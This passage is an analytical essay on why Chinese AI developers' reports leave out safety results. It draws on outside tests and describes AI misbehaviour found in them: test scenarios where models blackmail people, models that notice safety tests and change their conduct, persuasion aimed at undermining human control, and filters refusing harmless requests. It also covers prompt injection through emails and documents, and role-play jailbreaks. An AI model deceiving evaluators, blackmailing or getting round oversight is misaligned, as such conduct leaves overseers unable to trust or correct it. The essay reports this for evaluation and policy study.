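It also can't explain why reports omit risks that the tests don't cover. None of the 31 risks specifically concerns hacking or chemical or biological weapons. The 2024 version contained only general cautions to providers about such uses, and about AI that might deceive people or copy itself. Chinese companies have no legal duty to test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*.

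The political rules may give developers a commercial reason to leave some safety work out of their reports. A paragraph about protecting the national image could put off customers abroad, even if it pleased Chinese officials. This is a guess about motive, but it would help explain why Alibaba discusses politically sensitive content in its paper on Qwen3Guard and not in its main report.

### Tests that other organizations run or hold

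The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated research institute, launched a safety benchmark for Chinese models in April 2024. Companies register their models for a round of tests. CAICT issues certificates and publicizes results, but it anonymizes most of the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

In July 2025 CAICT released risk ratings for 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Z.ai's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model's risk "controllable", three low, nine medium and two high. Since only four models rated below medium, at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been medium or high. The totals alone don't show that Z.ai had any model rated medium or high, because its four models could have been the four below medium. The same is true of DeepSeek, since both of its models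 could have been among those four.

CAICT also reported that attempts to induce bad behavior raised one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output by 200%. The sentence ChinAI quotes doesn't name the model or give the starting rate, so the rate could have risen from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. CAICT did name DeepSeek's R1 in a joint test with Ant Group that found sensitive content in 6% of the model's reasoning processes.

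A developer with a certificate may feel less need to publish its own results. However, CAICT tests finished models, so its tests don't replace an account of how a developer taught a model to refuse.

Chinese law also directs information about software vulnerabilities to the state. According to the Atlantic Council, the rules prohibit researchers from publishing a vulnerability before a patch is available unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the industry ministry. They also prohibit publishing code that shows how to exploit one. In 2021 regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because it hadn't told them about a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software.

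Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai opened its public ledger of vulnerabilities on August 14, 2026. The ledger contained 2,436 vulnerabilities, the oldest dating from 1981. On its front page, Z.ai rated 1,097 of them critical or high in severity and listed only 53, or 2%, as public.

According to Colville, Z.ai claimed that its ledger of software vulnerabilities listed only ones that were already public. He takes the ledger's later removal as a sign that even companies willing to disclose depend on the government's permission, though he doesn't cite an order to take it down. The ledger covered flaws in other people's software, so its removal is weak evidence about why a developer would leave refusal training out of a model report.

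A company also has to tell officials when and where a serious cybersecurity incident happened, how bad it was, what the company did about it and whether that worked, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). Outsiders would want much the same information about an agent that escaped its sandbox.

### The draft export ban

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list. The draft would ban exports of 14 and require licenses for 26, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The journalists Ding and Anderson report that the ban would cover AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The consultation ran until November 15, according to The News International's *China proposes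 tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry*, but exporters had to start registering immediately.

A developer now has a reason not to advertise a high score on a hacking test. For example, an official deciding whether the ban applies to GLM-5.3 could use its ExploitBench score as evidence.

The draft could even discourage developers from publishing some safety results. It would restrict exports of core technology for certain models, including those that rank in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). So a developer might not want to prove that its model is among the safest. But the draft wouldn't cover research already in the public domain, which is a reason to publish early.

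Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have already released models with weaker offensive and stronger defensive cyber skills, and that Alibaba released its latest flagship without publishing its weights. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing offensive material from training balances cost and effectiveness well but can't eliminate the risk. If a developer described this work in a post-training section, it would count as harmlessness text.

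The draft can't be the reason for the zeros in this report's tables, though, because all five developers published the counted reports months before it. Their disclosure of cyber results was already inconsistent. Z.ai gave a CyberGym score for GLM-5 but reported no results on cyber benchmarks for GLM-5.2, according to CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models. Z.ai then gave two scores when it launched GLM-5.3. It had cyber skills to report for GLM-5.2 as well, since CAISI's own tests put that model roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in this area.

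### What developers have to publish

| Rules | What developers publish | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Summaries of safety frameworks and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | The full frameworks and model reports |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of risks from internal use |
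| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as in California | Reports of safety incidents, normally within 72 hours |
| China's national standard | A service's suitable uses and limitations, with a summary of its models and algorithms | The safety assessment, on filing |

The European code resembles China's filing system in that officials get the detail and the public gets a summary at most. The code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. California gives the public more by requiring large developers to disclose what their risk assessments found and how far outside evaluators took part, though developers can redact trade secrets and information that would endanger public safety.

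These duties don't apply to every developer. California's requirement to publish risk assessments covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of training tokens. With the 33 trillion tokens DeepSeek used for the larger V4 model, $N$ would have to be about 500 billion to reach the threshold. DeepSeek's models use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token, so V4 is probably well below it.

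A company could follow all these rules and still publish a technical report that doesn't cover harmlessness. SB 53, for example, requires something like a system card, which covers risks and tests, but it doesn't require an account of refusal training. The law also can't have started the American custom of publishing such cards, because it took effect in January 2026, after OpenAI had published one for gpt-oss and Anthropic had published one for Opus 4.5.

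China's standard requires companies to put their disclosures where users will easily see them, such as a service's homepage. A general statement about a service can meet this requirement, so DeepSeek did not need to give results for each model. Its general document on how its models work covers much of the required information, including the models' limitations, which may be why DeepSeek wrote about safety data there and not in the V4 report.

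The Chinese government is paying more attention to the dangers of advanced AI. The CAC's updated safety governance framework, released in September 2026, warns about models that resist shutdown, deceive evaluators or escape their sandboxes, according to The Indian Express' *China's Z.ai disables AI coding assistant features after security issue*. Earlier editions were guidance, with no penalties for companies that ignored them, and neither The Indian Express nor NDTV reports that the new edition requires developers to publish test results. In an interview that ChinAI summarizes, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan says China's rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-team tests and rely mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

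Chinese companies' voluntary AI Safety Commitments include red-team tests and transparency about what frontier models can and can't do, in language similar to the international Seoul Commitments, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Z.ai was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul Commitments at the 2024 summit.

These promises haven't made safety reporting standard practice. Only five of ten leading Chinese AI companies reported results of safety evaluations between June 2025 and May 2026, according to a count by the Beijing consultancy Concordia, cited by NDTV. A company that publishes no results therefore isn't unusual, and one that publishes a bad result may look worse than rivals that ran no test.

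The American custom of reporting safety work isn't as widespread as it looks, either. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* says that Chinese safeguards are weaker than the leading American ones, but argues that OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the difference. The AI Safety Index's grades show a similar pattern for disclosure, with Meta and xAI much closer to the Chinese companies than to Anthropic.

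### Readers who want methods

Engineers read technical reports to learn how to build a model or to decide whether to use one. They can apply DeepSeek's fix for interrupted answers to their own training, but they would learn little from a sentence about adding refusals to the fine-tuning data, which most developers already know how to do.

Mistral's report is good evidence for this explanation, because Mistral is a French company outside China's filing system, and the report's post-training section still has no text on harmlessness, honesty or values. It also fits that Alibaba described Qwen3Guard in a separate paper, where safety researchers could find the work, and that R1's safety report accompanied a version for *Nature*, a journal with a much wider readership.

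But this explanation fits routine safety training better than new methods. Moonshot's attack loop and Nvidia's way of choosing between a refusal and a partial answer are also engineering, and both companies reported them. If another developer had invented a better way to resist jailbreaks, its engineers would probably have wanted credit for it.

### The possibility that little was done

A developer may leave safety work out of a report because it did very little. tech360.tv's *Chinese AI Companies Defend Their Safety Practices Amid Western Criticism* reports that Tu Jinhao, a former DeepSeek researcher, said on a podcast that the race to catch up with the United States had overshadowed safety work in China, and that most computing power went to training models. Tu was in a position to know about DeepSeek, one of the five developers, but the article only briefly summarizes his remarks and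 gives no figures.

Some developers may also not have seen the need. In September 2026, Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested that Chinese models may not be advanced enough for their developers to notice the risks American companies describe (The Standard, *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*). He argued that the developers might need to speed up until they could notice them. DeepSeek's paper on its misbehaving agents makes it harder to accept that Chinese models are not yet advanced enough.

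Moonshot began a review after researchers got its Kimi models to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*. Any safety training Moonshot did was not enough to prevent those answers, but it may still have done some, since researchers also get past safeguards that other companies describe in hundreds of pages.

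The filing rules are the main reason to think that each of the five did some safety work. A model with no training in refusals would be unlikely to turn down the required 95% of the questions it should refuse. But a developer could concentrate on the subjects the standard covers and do little about hacking or weapons.

In February 2026, industry insiders argued that Chinese companies deal with AI's risks in their own way and shouldn't be judged by Western standards, according to The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism*. They have a point about what outsiders measure, since a developer can spend months teaching a model to meet China's rules on political content and get no credit for it in an index that covers loss of control.

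China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that standards the Cyberspace Administration of China released in March 2025 in the name of AI safety include the Communist Party's system of information control. On this view, some of what Chinese developers call safety work is censorship, and doing more of it would not make a model safer for its users.

The developers may be right that outsiders overlook their safety work, and their critics may also be right about the purpose of some of it. But cultural differences don't explain why a report has no refusal rate for requests about nerve agents, which are equally deadly in China and the United States. If Chinese companies do manage these risks in their own way, people who download their models need an explanation all the more because the methods are unfamiliar.

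## What silence in a report does and does not show

Readers who find nothing about harmful requests in a developer's report tend to conclude that the developer did no safety training, that it ran no safety tests, that its model is unsafe, or that outsiders can't check its safety work. These conclusions are easy to confuse, but each needs different evidence.

| Conclusion | Evidence that would settle it |
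|---|---|
| The developer did no safety training | Training records, or the model's behavior before and after post-training |
| The developer ran no safety tests | Test records, or a statement from the developer |
| The model is unsafe | Tests of the model |
| Outsiders can't check the developer's safety work | The report and the developer's other publications |

Documents alone can support only the last conclusion, and even then a reader has to look beyond the report. DeepSeek's safety results for R1, for example, came with the *Nature* version and not the preprint. Outsiders can also test an open-weight model themselves, but they can't learn from this what the developer trained the model on, what it tested before release, or what it knew when it decided to publish.

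### How much silence should change an estimate

If a developer leaves safety training out of its report, a reader should think it somewhat less likely that the developer did any. How much less depends on how often developers who do the work leave it out too. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the change:

$$P(D \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(S \mid D)\,P(D) + P(S \mid \text{not } D)\,P(\text{not } D)}$$

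Here $D$ means that the developer did safety training and $S$ means that its report is silent about it.

Suppose a reader starts with a probability of 0.7 that the developer did the training. Suppose also that 98% of developers who do none are silent, and the other 2% make an empty claim. All the inputs in this example are assumptions. Out of 1,000 developers, 700 do the training and 300 don't, and 294 of those 300 are silent.

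If 80% of the developers who do the training are silent, they add 560 silent reports, for a total of 854. The probability that a silent developer did the training is then 560 out of 854, or about 0.66, down from 0.7. If only 10% of them are silent, they add 70, and the probability falls to 70 out of 364, or about 0.19.

| Share of developers doing the training who are silent | Result if the reader starts at 0.70 | Result if the reader starts at 0.95 |
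|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.66 |

The right-hand column is for a reader who thinks China's filing rules make some refusal training almost certain. If a report doesn't mention such training, that reader should still believe it took place, even under the assumption least favorable to the developer.

SemiAnalysis's audit found no safety disclosure for about 95% of 857 Chinese releases, which gives a rough idea of which row is more realistic. With a starting probability of 0.7, the 80% assumption predicts silence in 85% of cases and the 10% assumption predicts it in 36%. For the 10% assumption to produce 95% silence, only about 3% of the releases could have had any safety training. The comparison is loose, because many of those releases were variants or research models that may have had no safety training of their own. Still, a reader can learn little from one more silent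 report when nearly all of them are silent.

The reader's initial estimate also depends on the subject. Chinese companies have no legal duty to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, so a reader might start with a probability of 0.2 that a company ran such a test. If 80% of the companies that run one don't report it, a report that doesn't mention the test lowers the probability only to 0.17, so the reader's doubt comes mostly from what they believed before opening the report.

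### Safety training that developers didn't report

Z.ai published no results on safeguards when it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. For the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), American testers at CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on their own servers, without Z.ai's filters. They sent it 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a plainly malicious or unauthorized purpose. They then tried 30 public jailbreaks and used whichever worked best against each model.

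GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests with or without a jailbreak. The best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed, and so less useful to an attacker.

The testers also tried to hijack the model while it worked as an agent, by hiding instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of the public attacks succeeded. Attacks that CAISI's own software tailored to the model succeeded more often, though GLM-5.2 seemed to resist them for longer than the other open-weight models tested. Z.ai had reported nothing about this either, and its silence wasn't a sign of a bad result.

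A base model has no settled tendency to refuse, so GLM-5.2 must have learned to refuse during training. Z.ai may have written refusal examples, or the model may have learned from another model's answers. CAISI's tests show that the model learned some caution, but not which way it learned it.

Moonshot's K2 report has only one short passage about values. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2, was highly censored in Chinese, at a rate similar to that of the most censored Chinese model it had tested, a DeepSeek model. Kimi K2 Thinking was relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Filtered pre-training data could account for some of the censorship, but a reader who judged the model's political training by the passage in the K2 report would probably have underestimated it.

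### Whether anyone ran tests

Outsiders have more trouble establishing whether a developer tested a model than whether it did safety training, because testing doesn't change the weights. A company that ran red-team tests for a month and a company that ran none could release identical weights.

This uncertainty can last for months, as it did with R1. In February 2025, a month after R1's release, *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), an outside study using a Chinese-language benchmark, reported significant safety deficiencies in R1 and V3. DeepSeek's own safety report later proved that it had tested R1 at some point, but because the report came out eight months after the release, it can't by itself show that the tests were done beforehand.

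News coverage sometimes describes safety work that model reports leave out. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai carried out security reviews of GLM-5.3 and alerted organizations to weaknesses in their systems before it released the weights. Z.ai's earlier report on GLM-5 gave no reason to expect this.

Other organizations may also run tests that a developer doesn't. For example, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, covers seven areas of risk in recent models, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. Tests like these help the public, but they don't show what a developer knew when it released a model.

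Some tests are illegal for developers to run. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that American law doesn't allow developers to generate child sexual abuse material, even to find out whether a model can. Developers therefore test related concepts or skip the subject, and a missing result is weak evidence of how much they care about it.

### Whether a silent model is unsafe

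In November 2025 Holistic AI, a company that sells tools for governing AI, published tests of several Chinese models. It used about 300 prompts per model, a mixture of harmful, unethical, policy-sensitive and neutral ones. Kerravala (2025), in *The Chinese AI Surge*, gives the results:

| Model | Safe responses | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 (Thinking) | Over 99% | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 | Over 99% | 100% |
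| GPT-4.5 | Over 99% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Exp | 94% | 87% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 94% | 84% |
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | 87% | 32% |
| Kimi K2 (September version) | 81% | 42% |

Ranking MiniMax and Moonshot by their reports would have put them in the wrong order. Moonshot described K2's harmlessness training and published red-team results. MiniMax's post-training section for M2 doesn't mention harmlessness, yet M2 matched Claude on both measures.

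Sampling error can't explain a gap this large. With 300 prompts, the margin of error around K2's 81% is about four percentage points either way. Kerravala doesn't say how many prompts were jailbreaks, but even if there were only 50, the margin around 42% would be about 14 points.

There are better reasons for caution. Holistic AI has a commercial interest in showing that models differ and that buyers need help choosing, and Kerravala's article ends by recommending its platform. The prompts may have suited some models better than others. The test also measures M2's refusals without showing where they came from. M2 could have learned them from Claude's answers, which Anthropic accuses MiniMax of collecting, or from MiniMax's own safety training.

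Moonshot's launch post for Kimi K3 reported no test of harmlessness, and this model, by contrast, turned out to have weak safeguards against cyber misuse. The British AI Security Institute and CAISI tested it together and found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack a simulated network (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

The same tests show the limits of K3's abilities. The simulated attack had 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. On ExploitBench, K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best models reached it on about half of the 41 tasks. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real one would probably be harder to attack.

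K3 will attempt attacks that it often can't finish. Whether it is unsafe depends on whether the word refers to what a model will attempt or what someone could achieve with it, and a developer's silence doesn't establish either.

DeepSeek wrote nothing about harmlessness in its V4 report, and V4-Pro looks safe or unsafe depending on the test. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, used it for comparison with K3:

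- On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests where a lower score is safer, V4-Pro scored 0.032. This was the best score of the four models tested.
- In a fictional scenario that gave models a reason and an opportunity to blackmail someone, V4-Pro misbehaved 98% of the time. This was the worst result of the four.

Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, also found that a well-known, three-year-old jailbreak worked on V4-Pro but not on Qwen3.6-Max or Kimi K2.6, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Someone who had guessed from the V4 report that the model was unsafe would find support in two of these three results but would be wrong about the third.

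### What outside tests miss

Many people use a model through the company's website or API, with its filters on. CAISI tested the weights of GLM-5.2 without such filters, and warns that Z.ai's own API might have given different results. It tested the American models with their public safeguards on. This comparison is sensible for someone deciding what to run on their own computers, but the American models might look less cautious without those safeguards.

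Agarwal's audit shows how much this can matter. He tested K3 on Moonshot's hosted service, with its filter on and the model reasoning before it answered. He also tested the official weights on another company's servers, with no filter and with reasoning turned off.

| K3 test | Moonshot's service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehavior in the blackmail scenario | 4% | 22% to 26% |
| Honesty when there is pressure to lie (higher is better) | 0.94 | 0.51 |
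| Attempts to persuade people to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 70% | 4% |
| Refusals of unsafe requests | 98% | 86.5% |

The hosted service seems much safer on most of these tests, but it also refused most of the harmless requests. Agarwal attributes these refusals to Moonshot's filter, which often returned an empty answer. The weights refused very few harmless requests, but someone who tested only the service might have concluded that Moonshot had made K3 far too cautious.

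The audit can't show how much of the difference came from the filter, because Agarwal also changed the reasoning setting and the host. A third test, on the weights with reasoning turned on, would have helped separate these effects. Agarwal works alone and published the audit himself, so the figures need confirmation, though he has made the logs public.

A refusal rate in a developer's technical report could likewise apply to either the model's weights or the hosted service, and a reader planning to download the model needs to know which.

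Tests can also miss a problem because the model recognizes them. Neo Research put models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation, and measured how often they recognized the test and changed their behavior. The Next Web reports rates of 60% for Kimi K2.6, 39% for GLM-5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest rate, at nearly 80%, so this isn't unique to Chinese models. The Chinese models' rates had been near zero a few months earlier, according to the South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026).

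If a model behaved perfectly whenever it recognized a test, its results would understate its misbehavior by a predictable amount. Suppose it recognized 60% of tests and misbehaved in 4% of all tests. All the misbehavior would have occurred in the 40% it didn't recognize, so it would have misbehaved in 10% of those.

But Agarwal's results suggest that models aren't so consistent. K3's weights identified the blackmail scenario as a test 91% of the time and still misbehaved in at least 22% of cases. The cases where the model didn't identify the test could account for at most 9 percentage points, so in at least 13% of all cases it misbehaved even though it had identified the test. A model may misbehave because it treats nothing in the scenario as real. V4-Pro's reasoning also identified a scenario as fictional, which makes its 98% in Agarwal's audit harder to interpret.

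This also affects the assessment that China requires before a company launches a chatbot, which relies on the model behaving the same way after launch. If it doesn't, a developer could file honest results and still be wrong about how its model behaves.

Whether a model refuses also depends on the form of the request. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests but none of the ten tasks that involved building exploits step by step. Security professionals do this kind of work legitimately, so a model that always refused would be less useful to defenders, but an attacker could avoid many refusals by not mentioning the purpose. A report that gave only the refusal rate for openly malicious requests would be accurate but would leave this out.

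### The argument over DeepSeek-V3.2

DeepSeek released V3.2 on December 1, 2025, and claimed that it competed with the best American models. Critics noticed that the accompanying paper didn't mention safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* said that the company might have run such tests without publishing the results, but that skipping them would be "extremely irresponsible". thezvi, in *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow*, complained that DeepSeek hadn't included even a sentence claiming that it had run tests or explaining why they were unnecessary. David Manheim, whom thezvi quotes, made the same objection about the model card.

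Their argument doesn't depend on why DeepSeek was silent. It goes roughly like this:

1. A developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded.
2. People can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, so its refusals won't stop a determined attacker.
3. The main protection is therefore to find out before release whether the model has dangerous abilities.
4. If the developer publishes no such tests, nobody else can know whether it checked.

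The second step has good support. CAISI notes that people can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, and treats its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse one. Kale and colleagues also describe safeguards added by fine-tuning as easy to reverse.

If that step is right, though, readers should want reports to include tests of dangerous abilities, even in an appendix that adds nothing to the text share. A long passage on refusal training would give a report a high harmlessness share but show little about what an attacker could do once the refusals were gone. The single sentence that thezvi asked for would raise the depth level from 0 to 1, but it would not address the critics' main worry.

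One reply is that V3.2 wasn't dangerous. Transformer agrees that it probably wasn't capable enough to be, and one of thezvi's readers argued in the comments that current models pose no special danger beyond helping hackers. That danger has since become harder to dismiss. In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organizations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson, who don't say which version the hackers used or how much it helped. The following month, Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in Hong Kong that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm.

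Chinese models trail the American frontier, which is somewhat reassuring because American developers will usually have tested models of similar ability already. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind. But American companies can release a closed model with dangerous abilities and rely on filters and account bans to limit misuse. An open-weight model that reached the same level eight months later would have neither. The delay gives people valuable time to prepare, but someone still has to check when the open model reaches that level.

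Another of thezvi's readers thought Chinese companies would keep any safety work secret because the authorities wouldn't permit a public debate about it. This could well explain DeepSeek's silence, and it is a fair objection to concluding that DeepSeek did no safety work. It doesn't refute the critics' fourth step, because private tests don't help outsiders decide whether to trust a release.

The best reply is that outsiders can test open-weight models themselves, which they can't do as freely with closed ones. But these tests may come too late. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated three weeks after the release, by which time anyone could have had a copy. Moonshot handled K3 in a way that avoids this problem. It launched the service on July 16, 2026 and planned to release the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI published the first version of their assessment on July 23, so the public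 had an outside test before the release of the weights, which Moonshot couldn't undo. A developer that wanted to keep its own tests private could routinely launch the service before releasing the weights, and give testers more than a week in between.

DeepSeek later published a model card for V3.2, dated April 2026. The card describes the model's size, distribution and training data, but no safety tests (DeepSeek, 2026). Its paragraph on post-training repeats much of DeepSeek's general document but leaves out the claim about specialized safety data. People who use V3.2 through the API have to accept DeepSeek's terms of service, but the card lists only the permissive MIT license for people who download the weights.

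This card's silence is weaker evidence than the paper's, because a company that prefers not to discuss safety will leave it out of both documents. On the 80% assumption, two independent silences would lower the probability of safety training from 0.7 to 0.66 and then to 0.61, so the card should lower it by less than that second step.

DeepSeek's silence may also hurt the company, whatever it did in private. Transformer argues that doubts about Chinese safety work strengthen the case for American companies to cut corners and for Washington to restrict chip exports. If DeepSeek did test V3.2, it could have weakened both arguments with little effort by publishing a page of results.

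### When a report does describe safety work

Text about safety training is better evidence than silence, at least about whether the training happened. In the earlier example, 20% of developers who did the training wrote about it, compared with 2% of those who didn't. A reader who starts with a probability of 0.7 that a developer did the training should raise it to about 0.96 after finding such text. A detailed account like Moonshot's, in which three models attack, answer and judge, would be harder to make up than a single sentence, so it should count for more.

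A report's description of safety training doesn't show that the training worked. Moonshot's attack model rewrote harmful requests as role-play and fiction so that K2 could learn to refuse them. Yet Holistic AI found that role-play and "movie scene" jailbreaks got past the safeguards of Kimi and Qwen models in more than 70% of attempts. K2 might have done even worse without the training, but readers can't tell from the report's description of the method how much difference it made.

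Published results can also mislead, because developers choose which tests to include. CAISI found an example when it evaluated V4's general abilities. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, V4 was roughly level with American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, which it had chosen in advance and which included some that weren't public, V4 performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's figures could still have been correct. CAISI reproduced one of them, on a science test, to check its own setup.

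A developer could select safety tests in the same way. If a model resists old jailbreaks but not new ones, a table of only the old ones would still get a depth level of 3 and a good benchmark share. A result deserves more weight if someone outside the company chose the test, or if the developer has also published unfavorable results, as Alibaba did with Qwen2's failures on pornography.

Long reports don't guarantee good behavior either. Anthropic publishes system cards of more than 200 pages, and has still had to disclose that its agents attacked outside systems during tests. UK AISI has described risks of autonomy and deception that appeared in its cyber tests without specific prompting. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, so the public versions might not have behaved the same way. As with the downloaded version of K3, readers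 need to know what was switched on to interpret the result.
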